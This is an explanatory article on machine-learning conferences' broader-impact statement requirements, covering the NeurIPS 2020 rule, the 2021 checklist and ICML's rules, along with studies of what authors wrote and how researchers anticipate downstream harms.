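# Broader-impact statements and whether they make machine-learning researchers anticipate harms

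## The 2020 requirement and the dispute over researchers' foresight

A broader-impact statement is a passage in a research paper on the work's possible effects on society. These statements became common in machine learning after the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required one in every submission in 2020. Supporters hoped the requirement would make researchers think about downstream harm, meaning harm from later use of their results rather than from the research process. Critics doubted that people who design algorithms can predict what others will do with them. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist question in 2021, but the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later introduced its own requirement, as Jessica Hullman noted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

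NeurIPS meets once a year, and its thirty-fourth meeting took place online in December 2020. Its papers range from optimisation theory to computer vision, robotics, brain imaging and privacy. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their main work at conferences rather than in journals. The conferences choose papers by peer review, in which authors submit anonymous manuscripts, other researchers read and score them, and senior organisers decide which to accept. The organisers of ICML's 2020 review, which handled 4,990 submissions, wrote in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* that publications in top venues often significantly affect researchers' careers. Whoever sets the submission rules can therefore get thousands of researchers to write something they would otherwise have skipped.

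### From a proposal to a rule

Twelve members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed using peer review to address downstream harm. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first published as a blog post in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms. They compared this to a medical literature that reports what a treatment cures but omits its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would support their claims about each impact with citations, perhaps in a section near the end of the paper, and suggest technologies or policies that could reduce the harm.

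Hecht and colleagues wanted the standard for what counts as "reasonable" to be lenient at first. They suggested one possible threshold, which was that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. They argued that conferences should not reject a paper merely because the research would do more harm than good, although a researcher who keeps choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get or keep a job. They did want papers rejected for failing to discuss harms. For example, they expected reviewers to reject a paper that promised earlier diagnosis from people's movements or social-media posts without discussing privacy and discrimination.

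Hecht and colleagues also answered the objection that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They pointed out that researchers already make uncertain predictions when they justify a project by its benefits. They also argued that many harms are predictable enough, writing that it "was obvious many years ago" that self-driving vehicles could disrupt the job market. This is a fair reply to people who speculate about benefits but refuse to speculate about harms, but it does less to show that researchers can foresee new harms. A threshold based on press coverage picks out harms that journalists have already found, so an author could meet it by reading the news. Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to write boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

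NeurIPS adopted a similar rule two years later. In the *Call For Papers* (2020), the four program chairs required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit and would appear with the published paper, as the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*.

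NeurIPS's *FAQ for Authors* (2020) allowed researchers to write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a particular application in view. It also supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". A statement that contains nothing more than this is an opt-out. Allowing one for general work is a little odd, since a method that isn't designed for a particular application may have many. For everyone else, the FAQ provided a short template with slots for a benefit, a harm and the result of a system failure, and it referred authors to Hecht and colleagues for general guidance.

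The organisers were less clear about whether a statement could lead to rejection. According to the FAQ, reviewers could not reject a submission solely because of its broader-impact section. Yet the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for instance where a method, application or data set reinforced unfair bias or had harm as its primary purpose. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) partly reconcile the two. The review form had one item on whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact and another on whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to keep their score independent of their answer to the second item, where a yes counted as an ethics flag. If the area chair, the organiser in charge of the paper, shared the concern, the paper could go to ethics review by people with expertise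 in both ethics and machine learning.

The rules allowed rejection for harmful research but not for a poor statement, though the distinction was less sharp in practice. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, reported that 13 papers with ethics flags and strong technical reviews went to the ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader-impact section or remove problematic data sets. An adequate statement could thus become a condition of acceptance, at least for a flagged paper. A cautious author might also have worried that describing possible misuse frankly would lead a reviewer to flag the paper.

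### Can researchers foresee harms?

On 12 December 2020, during the conference, five researchers held a workshop on the new rules: Carolyn Ashurst of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) described a split over the rules. Some saw them as a crucial first step towards making ethical reflection part of research. Others feared that AI researchers are badly placed to reason about the effects of their work, because doing so may require different expertise and other people's involvement. In their call for participation (2020), the organisers asked, "Who is best placed to anticipate and address potential research impacts?" Campbell (2021), in an account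 of the workshop with the same title, explained that they gave most of the day to panels because social media had not always been conducive to productive disagreement on the subject. The organisers also accepted 15 papers, including a survey of NeurIPS authors.

Prunkl and colleagues present the case for researchers' foresight and most of the case against it. The argument in favour is that researchers know their method best and know about it before anyone else, and that an early warning leaves time to act.

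The inventors of a method usually understand it better than outsiders do, and Prunkl and colleagues infer that they are well placed to anticipate its applications and to identify its technical limitations and the risks that come with them. But knowing how a method works is different from knowing what people will use it for. Machine learning is a general-purpose technology, and one technique may have a very broad range of applications. A faster way to train image-recognition systems helps both hospitals looking for tumours and police forces looking for faces, and the inventor may have had neither in mind. Prunkl and colleagues themselves call the task notoriously difficult, especially for foundational research, and the computer scientist Eytan Adar worried that authors would end up writing "speculative fiction". The objection is strongest for theoretical papers and much weaker for a paper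 that presents, say, a system for generating realistic video of real people, where the inventors can name the likely abuse as easily as anyone.

Researchers also know about a new technology early, so their warnings could help regulators respond sooner. Regulators tend to respond to a disruptive technology long after its invention, a lag that Prunkl and colleagues call the "pacing problem". But what researchers know at that point is mostly technical. They seldom have training in how institutions and social groups respond to a new tool, and they may never have met the people it will affect. Prunkl and colleagues question why a computer scientist should be expected to do an ethicist's work, when it would seem inappropriate to ask an ethicist to certify that a computationally feasible method exists for some notion of fairness.

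Hecht and colleagues thought that foreseeing harms required less expertise. They recalled that the comedian Kumail Nanjiani had visited technology companies and surprised their staff by asking about negative uses, and they concluded that if he could think of such uses, so could computer scientists. This is surely right for some harms, since no one needs sociology to see that a robot that does a care worker's job may put that worker out of work. Another of their examples is harder to foresee. A device that lets disabled people manage without a human helper may also deprive them of company they valued, and a designer would learn this most reliably by asking them.

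The remaining premise is that early warning gives people time to act. Researchers could look for ways to make the harm less likely or less severe, or take their work in another direction, and legislators could act before the damage occurs. But this depends on warnings about harms worth acting on, and authors have reasons to write about other ones. Prunkl and colleagues expected researchers to face pressure to stress benefits and to discuss only minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their employer's interests. A company may fear legal liability for a danger that its own staff have described in print. Writing a good statement also takes time away from the paper just before a deadline and does little for the paper's chances of acceptance.

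Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the environmental, health, societal and other risks of their projects. Most listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more extensively with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The trial was in another field, and it cannot show whether incentives or inexperience did more to narrow the lists. But the applicants were writing before their projects began, whereas NeurIPS authors write after the research is complete. Whatever they foresee comes too late to change the study's design, though it might still affect what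 they release or work on next.

### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, a paper for the same workshop, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) conjectured that researchers often miss harms because of "failures of imagination". The phrase comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too unimaginative to capture the complexity of the future. Boyarskaya and her colleagues argued that checklists may not solve the problem, because a general list tends to ignore differences between technologies and between the people they affect, and may itself narrow what its users think of.

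Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 accepted NeurIPS papers that had been posted as preprints before the conference, to see how authors had understood the new rule. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments, or recognised harm only in war and mass disaster. Others left the responsibility to engineers who might misuse the algorithm, or treated the statement as a sales pitch. One team acknowledged that its method could fail in extreme circumstances but declared that this would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". The three researchers also praised authors who admitted uncertainty, who asked whether a proposed safeguard had risks of its own, or who named a group that stood to lose, such as people paid to label data by hand. One paper's statement both shifted responsibility to engineers and considered a variety of affected people.

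Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred, and their sample included only what authors had posted before the workshop's deadline. Their study therefore shows that these patterns existed, but not how common they were.

Boyarskaya and colleagues proposed helping authors imagine harms in more detail. They said authors should ask who is vulnerable, including people who never use the system, what control those people have over it, and in what circumstances it could hurt them. Authors should also consult people who may be affected and experts on the setting. This would help with harms that can be foreseen. But Boyarskaya and colleagues also cite a less hopeful idea, the dilemma that David Collingridge described in the 1980s: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. If Collingridge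 is right about a given technology, better prompts will not help its inventors foresee its harms while it is still easy to change. The dispute over researchers' foresight is largely about how many harms cannot be foreseen at that stage.

### Kinds of consequence and kinds of fault

The debate's vocabulary tends to blur this question. An unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed at, even if someone foresaw it, while an unanticipated consequence is one that nobody involved foresaw. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay was about the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action, but "unintended" has since become the usual word. Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock objected in 2020 that talk of unintended consequences lets designers off too lightly, since it makes harms that they could have anticipated sound like accidents. If a team builds a care robot to cut costs, knowing that some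 care workers will lose their jobs, the job losses are unintended but anticipated. Suppose instead that a team builds a program to judge whether product reviews are favourable, and others later use it to look for signs of suicidal intent. If nobody involved had thought of that use, its harms are both unintended and unanticipated.

Failing to anticipate a harm is not always blameworthy. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science who spoke on the workshop's peer-review panel, separates recklessness from negligence in her work on scientists' responsibilities. Researchers are reckless if they know of an unreasonable risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they miss one that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. For example, a group is reckless if it releases a face-swapping tool without safeguards, knowing that people use such tools to make pornography of others without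 their consent. A group that publishes patients' location records is negligent if it never asks whether someone could identify the patients.

An impact statement may cure negligence, because it makes authors look for possible harms, but it cannot by itself cure recklessness. An author who describes a grave risk and then does nothing about it has only gone from being negligent to being reckless.

### Three tests

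Impact statements can therefore "work" in several senses, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Statements show engagement if authors discuss harms seriously, saying what could go wrong, for whom and how, even though an opt-out or a stock phrase would satisfy the rule. A careful reader can judge this from the statements alone. Statements show foresight if they name the harms that later occur, which someone has to check by comparing them with subsequent events. The requirement changes conduct if researchers do their research differently because of it, for example by dropping a project, withholding a data set or adding a safeguard. Establishing this takes evidence of what researchers did and what they would have done without the requirement.

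A paper can pass one test and fail the others. Its authors may write a thoughtful page about biased data but miss the fraud that their system later makes easy. They may predict the fraud exactly but still release the code unchanged and on schedule. Or they may remove a data set because an ethics reviewer made that a condition of acceptance, without having foreseen any harm themselves.

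## What authors wrote under the requirement and under the checklist

Every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 carried a broader-impact statement, almost 1,900 in all. One team of researchers closely read a sample of 300, and another measured length and wording across the whole set. Most authors wrote something, though usually only a short paragraph, and they seem to have written more readily about benefits than harms.

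### Themes in 300 statements

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put the conference's 1,899 papers in random order and read the statements in that order. One of them marked passages and grouped them into themes, with no topics fixed in advance, and all three met periodically to discuss whether the groups made sense. They stopped at 300 statements, when new ones added little, and then went back through all 300 to count the themes. With a random sample of this size, each percentage should be within about five points of what the same reader would have found in the full set, but the figures depend largely on that reader's judgement.

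The table gives the shares for six of the themes, with examples from the statements.

| Theme | Share of statements | A benefit that authors named | A harm that authors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Cheaper parcel delivery by drones | Unexpected loss of privacy |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Correcting bias in labelled data | Genetic scores that work less well for people without European ancestry |
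| Privacy | 19.3% | Processing data on the user's own device | Targeting people by their patterns of activity |
| Environment | 10% | A smaller carbon footprint for building models | The energy that a method consumes |
| Labour | 6.3% | Higher productivity for skilled workers | Job losses among community health workers |
| Media and misinformation | 6% | Detecting fake news | Producing fake images |

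These percentages count mentions of a topic, including those that aren't warnings. An author who claimed to protect privacy counts the same as one who feared surveillance. Authors mostly described efficiency as a technical virtue and often didn't say how it would benefit anyone. Some used "bias" in a statistical sense unrelated to discrimination. The low figures for labour and misinformation are also hard to interpret, since many NeurIPS papers have no obvious connection with either.

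The better statements show engagement. One team's algorithm could plan across thousands of processes at once, far more than a person could, and the team warned that this might encourage automated calls and texts that displace community health workers. Other authors described benefits at length and added a single sentence about harms at the end, for instance that any reinforcement-learning method might have military uses. Some wrote only that "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts". Unfortunately, Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many authors left out harms altogether.

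The researchers who analyzed the statements also counted how often authors gave specifics. In 64.3% of the statements, authors mentioned who might be affected, though often only as a field such as healthcare or as other researchers. In only 10.3% did they give any time frame, and they usually just separated immediate effects from long-term ones. In 24%, authors said or implied who should act to prevent harm. They named practitioners, companies and policymakers as well as researchers, and a few took on some of the work themselves. In another 7.3%, authors recommended a step without saying who should take it.

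Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested that authors reduce the risk of recklessness by recommending mitigations. This seems generous, because a recommendation that practitioners check for bias reduces the risk only if some practitioner reads it and has the means to check.

### Length, opt-outs and tone

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the final proceedings, which excluded one paper that had been taken down. The median length was 138 words. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

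Ashurst and colleagues looked for opt-outs among the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer, assuming that anyone who wrote more had made an attempt. They labelled each of the 361 by hand. Many were plainly opt-outs, but 74 were ambiguous. Some authors called the discussion inapplicable but then mentioned real applications, and one team conceded that its method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. The researchers counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, for a total of 185, or 10% of all papers. Counting none or all of them would have given 7% or 11%.

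The 10% figure depends more on the 60-word rule. An author who wrote 80 words explaining why a theorem has no consequences for society counts as having made an attempt, and so does one who wrote 200 words about benefits to other researchers. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many authors declined briefly, but it is probably too low as an estimate of how many avoided the subject.

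Opt-out rates varied by field. They were 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation, but only 2% for applications and 1% (one paper out of 77) for the social aspects of machine learning. This is roughly what one would expect, since NeurIPS had told theorists that they could skip the discussion. Perhaps more surprisingly, three quarters of them wrote something anyway. They may have found the exercise worthwhile, or thought it safer not to annoy a reviewer.

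Statement length also varied by field, but not always in line with the risks. Statements averaged 265 words in papers on health applications and 223 in those on language processing, excluding the GPT-3 paper. In computer vision, the field that produces face recognition and much of the technology behind fake video, they averaged 166, slightly below the conference mean of 169. But length is a weak measure of engagement. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when all worked in China, and Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that the difference could come from writing in a second language.

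To measure tone, the researchers used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms for "positive" and "negative". They then counted how often the words on each list appeared, excluding negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. It also contained 1.3 synonyms for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation", a smaller gap in absolute terms but a larger one in proportion.

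Ashurst and colleagues called these counts a "crude proxy". A statement can describe a benefit, such as help for hospitals, or a harm, such as translators losing their jobs, without using any word for "positive" or "negative". A word count may also score "false positive" as good, although a false positive in a cancer test is bad for the patient. NeurIPS had asked for "both positive and negative outcomes", so authors who repeated the instruction raised both totals. The difference of one word per statement is weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside the close reading by Nanayakkara and colleagues, who found that many statements leaned towards benefits and some described only benefits.

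Some authors may have emphasised benefits out of confusion rather than to hide something. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that they had mistaken the requirement for the broader-impact section of a grant application, where researchers are supposed to advertise the good their work will do. Authors also read the instructions in different ways. Some discussed only effects on their own technical field, some only effects within the next six months or so, and some only new risks that their paper had created.

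### Does a small improvement add any risk?

Authors who considered only new risks often gave a reason for doing so. Biggs and colleagues, in a statement that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, wrote that their method improved on existing capabilities but "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". They concluded that the method was unlikely to help anyone misuse a technology already available to everybody.

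This reasoning is sound when the older method is good enough for the misuse in question and the people likely to misuse it already have it. A paper's harm is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a stalker can already identify strangers with free software, a program that does the same job slightly faster changes little.

It fails if either condition doesn't hold. A small gain in quality can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold, such as the point at which viewers stop noticing that a video is fake. Lower cost or greater convenience can make an existing capability available to more people. Other authors in the same sample recognized this. One team, whose technique made images easier to create, wrote that it could lower the technical barrier for people who wanted to make harmful fakes. Another warned that cheaper devices for running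 neural networks could make surveillance worse.

Small improvements also add up. Suppose that 50 successive papers, each by a different team, cut the error rate of face recognition by 2% apiece. Each team can truthfully write that it changed very little, yet together the papers cut the error rate by almost two thirds (0.98 to the fiftieth power is about 0.36). If every team leaves out the risk because it belongs to the field as a whole, nobody writes about it.

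Calling a contribution incremental also doesn't explain why it would bring benefits but not harms. An improvement too small to help a wrongdoer should usually be too small to help a hospital. There may be a reason for the difference, for example if only hospitals have the data that the method needs, but authors who claim the benefit and deny the harm should give that reason.

### The 2021 checklist

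NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year. The four program chairs for 2021 explained why in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They had read authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, followed the workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted authors to think about these matters while writing the paper, so they put the checklist in the template that authors use from the start.

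The paper checklist covered reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and social effects. It included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors had to complete the checklist, but they could answer "no", and the chairs said that this was acceptable in some cases and not a ground for rejection. The chairs also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms, which addressed the worry that a frank statement would count against a paper.

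The chairs also began counting the discussion toward the page limit in 2021, and they raised the limit from eight pages to nine. Authors could now put the discussion wherever it fitted best instead of after the conclusion. But as Ashurst and colleagues noted, authors could also use the extra page for something else. A paragraph on harms now competed for space with another experiment or a clearer proof, and reviewers are more likely to complain if those are missing.

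In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied papers written under the checklist. Authors no longer had to use a standard heading, so the researchers wrote a program to search each paper and its appendix for five phrases, including "societal impact" and "negative impact". The program found a discussion in 768 of 2,334 papers (32.9%).

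The true share may be higher. The researchers read 12 of the 1,566 papers the program had rejected and found no missed discussions. But with a sample that small, the program could, by the usual statistical standard, have wrongly rejected up to 22% of the 1,566, in which case nearly half of all the papers discussed social impact. The program could also have wrongly counted some papers, for instance if they mentioned the "negative impact" of noisy data on accuracy.

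Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 768 discussions. Authors mentioned positive impacts in 36% of them, although NeurIPS had asked about negative ones. The great majority of these authors discussed harms too, but some wrote only about benefits. In 14% of the sample, authors blamed possible harm on malicious users, and they kept using the same few examples, such as fake videos, fake news and surveillance.

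Few authors discussed mitigation. They proposed a step in 11% of the discussions and carried one out in 2.2% (five papers). Some of the proposals were specific, such as network settings that would make it harder to extract hospital patients' data. Others were empty. One team wrote that its method might help people identify and discriminate against minorities, then recommended ensuring that it "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts".

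Even the five papers are doubtful evidence that the checklist changed what researchers did. In one of them, the harm was the environmental impact of training large models, and the mitigation was an approximation that reduced computation. Researchers routinely look for faster approximations, and these authors might well have done the same work without a checklist.

### Why the two years are hard to compare

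Ninety percent of authors attempted a statement in 2020, while a third discussed social impact in 2021. This difference doesn't show that authors stop thinking about harms when they aren't required to write about them, because NeurIPS had changed several things at once. It made the discussion optional, asked only about negative impacts, counted the discussion toward the page limit and gave authors more guidance. Any of these changes could have affected what they wrote. The papers were also different, and many authors had already written a statement once.

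Researchers studying these discussions also had to find them differently in each year, looking under a compulsory heading in 2020 papers and searching for phrases in 2021 papers. Most authors who discussed impacts in 2021 had chosen to do so. If the least interested authors stopped writing about impacts, the average discussion would look more thoughtful even if no individual author had become more thoughtful.

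The fall is still too large for missed discussions to explain. Even if nearly half of the 2021 papers discussed social impact, that is far below 90%. Making the section optional and counting it toward the page limit probably caused much of the fall. It is less clear how much useful discussion was lost, because many researchers who wrote nothing in 2021 might have written only two sentences in 2020, saying that their work had no ethical consequences.

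### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist but changed the question. By 2023, as Hullman noted, authors had to answer it only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The current version covers "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", as the 2020 rule did. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", where "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact. They must explain an answer of "no" or "N/A".

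Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors should point out a harm if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, they should mention that people could use better generative models to make deepfakes, but they need not mention that a generic algorithm for training neural networks would let people train deepfake models faster. This limit is sensible, since otherwise every paper on optimisation would carry the same warning. But it also means that nobody has to write about indirect harms, which readers are least likely to think of for themselves.

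In the preprint *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. They answered "N/A" to the checklist's question about societal impact, explaining that a benchmark has no obvious or direct links to harm. Yet many of their 49 data sets are medical, and they found that a common test can wrongly pass a model's probabilities as reliable when the data are incomplete. A doctor who trusted such a model could misjudge a patient's chances. If anything, their work makes this less likely, which is also a societal impact.

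Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, described AI agents at Meta that redesign a search-ranking system handling over a billion requests a day. They answered "no" on the checklist, explaining that they had discussed benefits but had not given an equally concrete account of risks "such as reward misspecification, adaptive overfitting, unsafe model changes", higher computing use and unequal effects on users. The answer is commendably honest but rather odd, because they named five risks when the form required an explanation but did not examine them in the paper's own section on broader impact.

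ICML, by contrast, requires a statement in a separate section outside the page limit. However, its 2026 call for papers exempts authors from substantial discussion where the consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". They may instead copy a stock statement that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors who use it effectively opt out, but they acknowledge potential consequences without naming any, whereas the sentence NeurIPS offered in 2020 let authors state that there were no foreseeable ones. ICML warns authors that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later raises an ethics flag.

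*Tool-Genesis*, a March 2026 preprint by Xia, Hu and colleagues, presents a test of AI agents that build their own software tools. Under the heading "Impact Statement", it reproduces ICML's instructions to authors instead of a statement, including the stock text and the advice to consider whether something more is needed. One preprint doesn't show how common this is. Because the stock text is fixed, anyone with the proceedings could count its use with a simple search, but the count would not distinguish authors who had thought about harms and found nothing worth saying from those who had pasted the text in without thinking about them.

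### Hullman's proposal

Hullman, who had worked on both studies of themes and responsibility, proposed a different remedy in 2024. Authors would discuss social effects in the related-work section, where they already compare their paper with earlier research, and cite critical scholarship on similar technologies. They would add their own views only where that scholarship left something out.

Hullman gave four reasons. Authors have little incentive to criticise their own work, but the critics they cite do not have this problem. Authors do not know how reviewers will judge an impact statement, but they do know the consequences of ignoring relevant literature. Most have no training in social questions and would do better to start from the work of people who do. Researchers also often write the related-work section early, when they might still change the research, though Hullman was less confident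 about this point.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, observed that the existing rules assume authors are uniquely placed to comment on the harms of their work before anyone uses it. Hullman replied that it is contradictory to say harms are hard to see and also expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. A commenter on the post objected that authors in a hurry would copy the same few citations from one another, and that a handful of critical papers would become standard references whether or not they were any good.

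Hullman's proposal would probably improve what authors write about known harms. A paragraph on face recognition that cites studies of wrongful arrests is more useful than one that only mentions "fairness". But the proposal shares a weakness with Hecht and colleagues' suggestion that authors cover harms already in the press. Scholars can only criticise what they have noticed, so the literature is thinnest for the newest methods. Hullman allowed for authors to fill such gaps, but they would then have to rely on their own foresight again.

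### What a statement leaves out

Statements are better evidence that authors engaged with possible harms than that they foresaw them. If an author writes "privacy", dozens of later events might fit, and because so few authors give a time frame, it is often unclear what would count as a wrong prediction.

It is even harder to tell from a statement whether writing it changed what the researchers did. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that most statements had been written near the end of a project, because they described the consequences of finished work. They recommended interviewing researchers to learn whether writing the statements had affected what they did next. Published statements also come only from researchers who went ahead with their projects. The requirement's greatest success would be a group abandoning a project after thinking about its harms, but that group would have no paper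 or statement to study.

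## What researchers report, and what helps them anticipate harms

Authors may write a weak statement because they cannot see what could go wrong, because they would rather not look, or because they lack the time, methods and colleagues to do it properly. The remedy depends on the reason. Training helps authors who can't see a harm, but not those who see it and keep quiet. Readers can't tell from a published statement which reason applies, so several teams have asked researchers directly. Others have given people some kind of help and recorded what changed.

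### A survey of authors in 2020

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 people online for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, while the first NeurIPS requirement was in force. Of these, 74% had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half said it was not challenging. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside their team, and the other six people looked for help or took some other approach.

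Authors who found the task easy may have been well prepared, or they may have skipped the hard part, as some comments suggest. One respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others did not feel qualified to judge the impact of their work, though some valued being made to think about it. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of good statements.

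The authors also had little reason to put more effort into the statements. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had not taken the statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

The sample is too small and too haphazard to support precise figures. NeurIPS received over 9,000 submissions in 2020, and the survey reached about 37 people who had submitted one. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of submitters who did not rely solely on their own team could plausibly have been from 8% to 31%. The sample was not random, because Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through email lists, Slack channels and social media, where people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. They also did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general. The survey is good evidence that some authors felt unqualified and others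 didn't take the exercise seriously, but it cannot show which group was larger.

### Interviews with academics

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but*. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs, and all did applied research that could lead to systems for the general public. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so on their own initiative. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

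Do and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have exaggerated their concern, so the interviewees' unanimous statement that anticipating harms is important is rather weak evidence. Their admissions of failings are more believable, because people are less likely to make those up to impress an interviewer.

The interviewees did respond once something had gone wrong. Eighteen recalled a project with unintended consequences, and 13 described how the experience had affected later decisions. Three had ended a project or dropped an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. Another spent more time on moderation than planned after learning from a user test that some people found a sharing app's content inappropriate. Much of this change came in response to users and critics rather than from the researchers' own foresight.

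Do and colleagues identified two main barriers to anticipating consequences. Researchers had no formal method for doing it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly. None of the interviewees reported using existing aids such as Envisioning Cards, a deck that helps designers think about long-term effects. Many had little experience in anticipating consequences and few collaborators from other backgrounds. Conference statements did not make up for this because, as one doctoral student put it, they made researchers think about society "when they are writing" rather than "when they are designing studies".

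Interviewees also tended to assume somebody else was checking. Students relied on their advisers to spot problems, while several professors thought ethics courses had prepared the students. Five interviewees relied on their institutional review board, the university committee that approves research on human subjects, although US rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Others thought harm was unlikely because they meant well, or because their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse.

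Better methods for anticipating harms would help with much of this, but not all. One interviewee said a computer-vision project had made it "easier for the [US National Security Agency] to spy on people". The researcher had not anticipated this but accepted it afterwards, because "that is kind of why they were funding us". A more imaginative researcher might have foreseen the problem and still accepted the funding.

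The interviewees all worked at universities with very high research activity, and Do and colleagues suspected that people whose research was further from applications might answer differently. If anything, theorists are likely to think about society less often, so the interviews probably don't understate how often researchers in general do so.

### Researchers in companies

Companies can turn a research result into a product within months, so their researchers might seem to have better reasons to think ahead. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 such researchers with experience at 12 companies. They found four factors that shaped whether researchers considered harms:

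- **Product teams.** Many researchers believed that their work affected society only through products. But they often did not know which products would use it, or how, and so they left the harms to the product teams.
- **Speed and optimism.** Companies celebrated innovation and rewarded fast releases. In one case, a product team had built a model into new features before the researchers could publish a paper on its limitations.
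- **Misconceptions.** All but two of the 25 confused downstream harm with research integrity or the treatment of research subjects.
- **Missing support.** Some teams held formal sessions on the benefits of a project but discussed its harms only in passing, if someone happened to raise them.

Researchers' confusion about downstream harm may be fairly easy to resolve, even though it looks like a lack of ability. One computational biologist could at first think only of bioweapons, and dismissed that risk, reasoning that the government would notice anyone building them. After working through a set of questions with the interviewer, the biologist identified ways people could accidentally misuse the research.

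Fear of raising harms is harder to address. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about misuse by users under 18, but said nothing for fear of being "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising harms with their managers. A better template would not have helped the junior researcher, who had already foreseen the harm, unless someone with authority wanted to read the answers.

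Sixteen of the 25 company researchers said that they began thinking about a conference's impact statement only near the deadline. Nanayakkara and colleagues had inferred a similar delay from the wording of the 2020 statements. They suggested that NeurIPS was partly to blame, because it had announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. The company researchers were speaking three years later, when the late announcement could no longer explain the delay.

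Deng and colleagues then designed an impact-assessment template with the same 25 researchers and 16 experts on assessment or responsible computing. Its 16 questions are divided into four sections, in which researchers describe the project, list its intended uses, consider who might gain or suffer, and plan mitigations. They consider harms from malicious use, accidental misuse and the intended use, since a system can hurt people even when everyone uses it as planned. To plan mitigations, they rank the risks by criteria including likelihood and size, and write down what they can do themselves and how they could get others to act.

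Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the template for a week on their current projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 returned to it at least once. The median response was 838 words long, about six times the median NeurIPS statement in 2020, although the template's 16 questions would produce more text than a single question. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern found some unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

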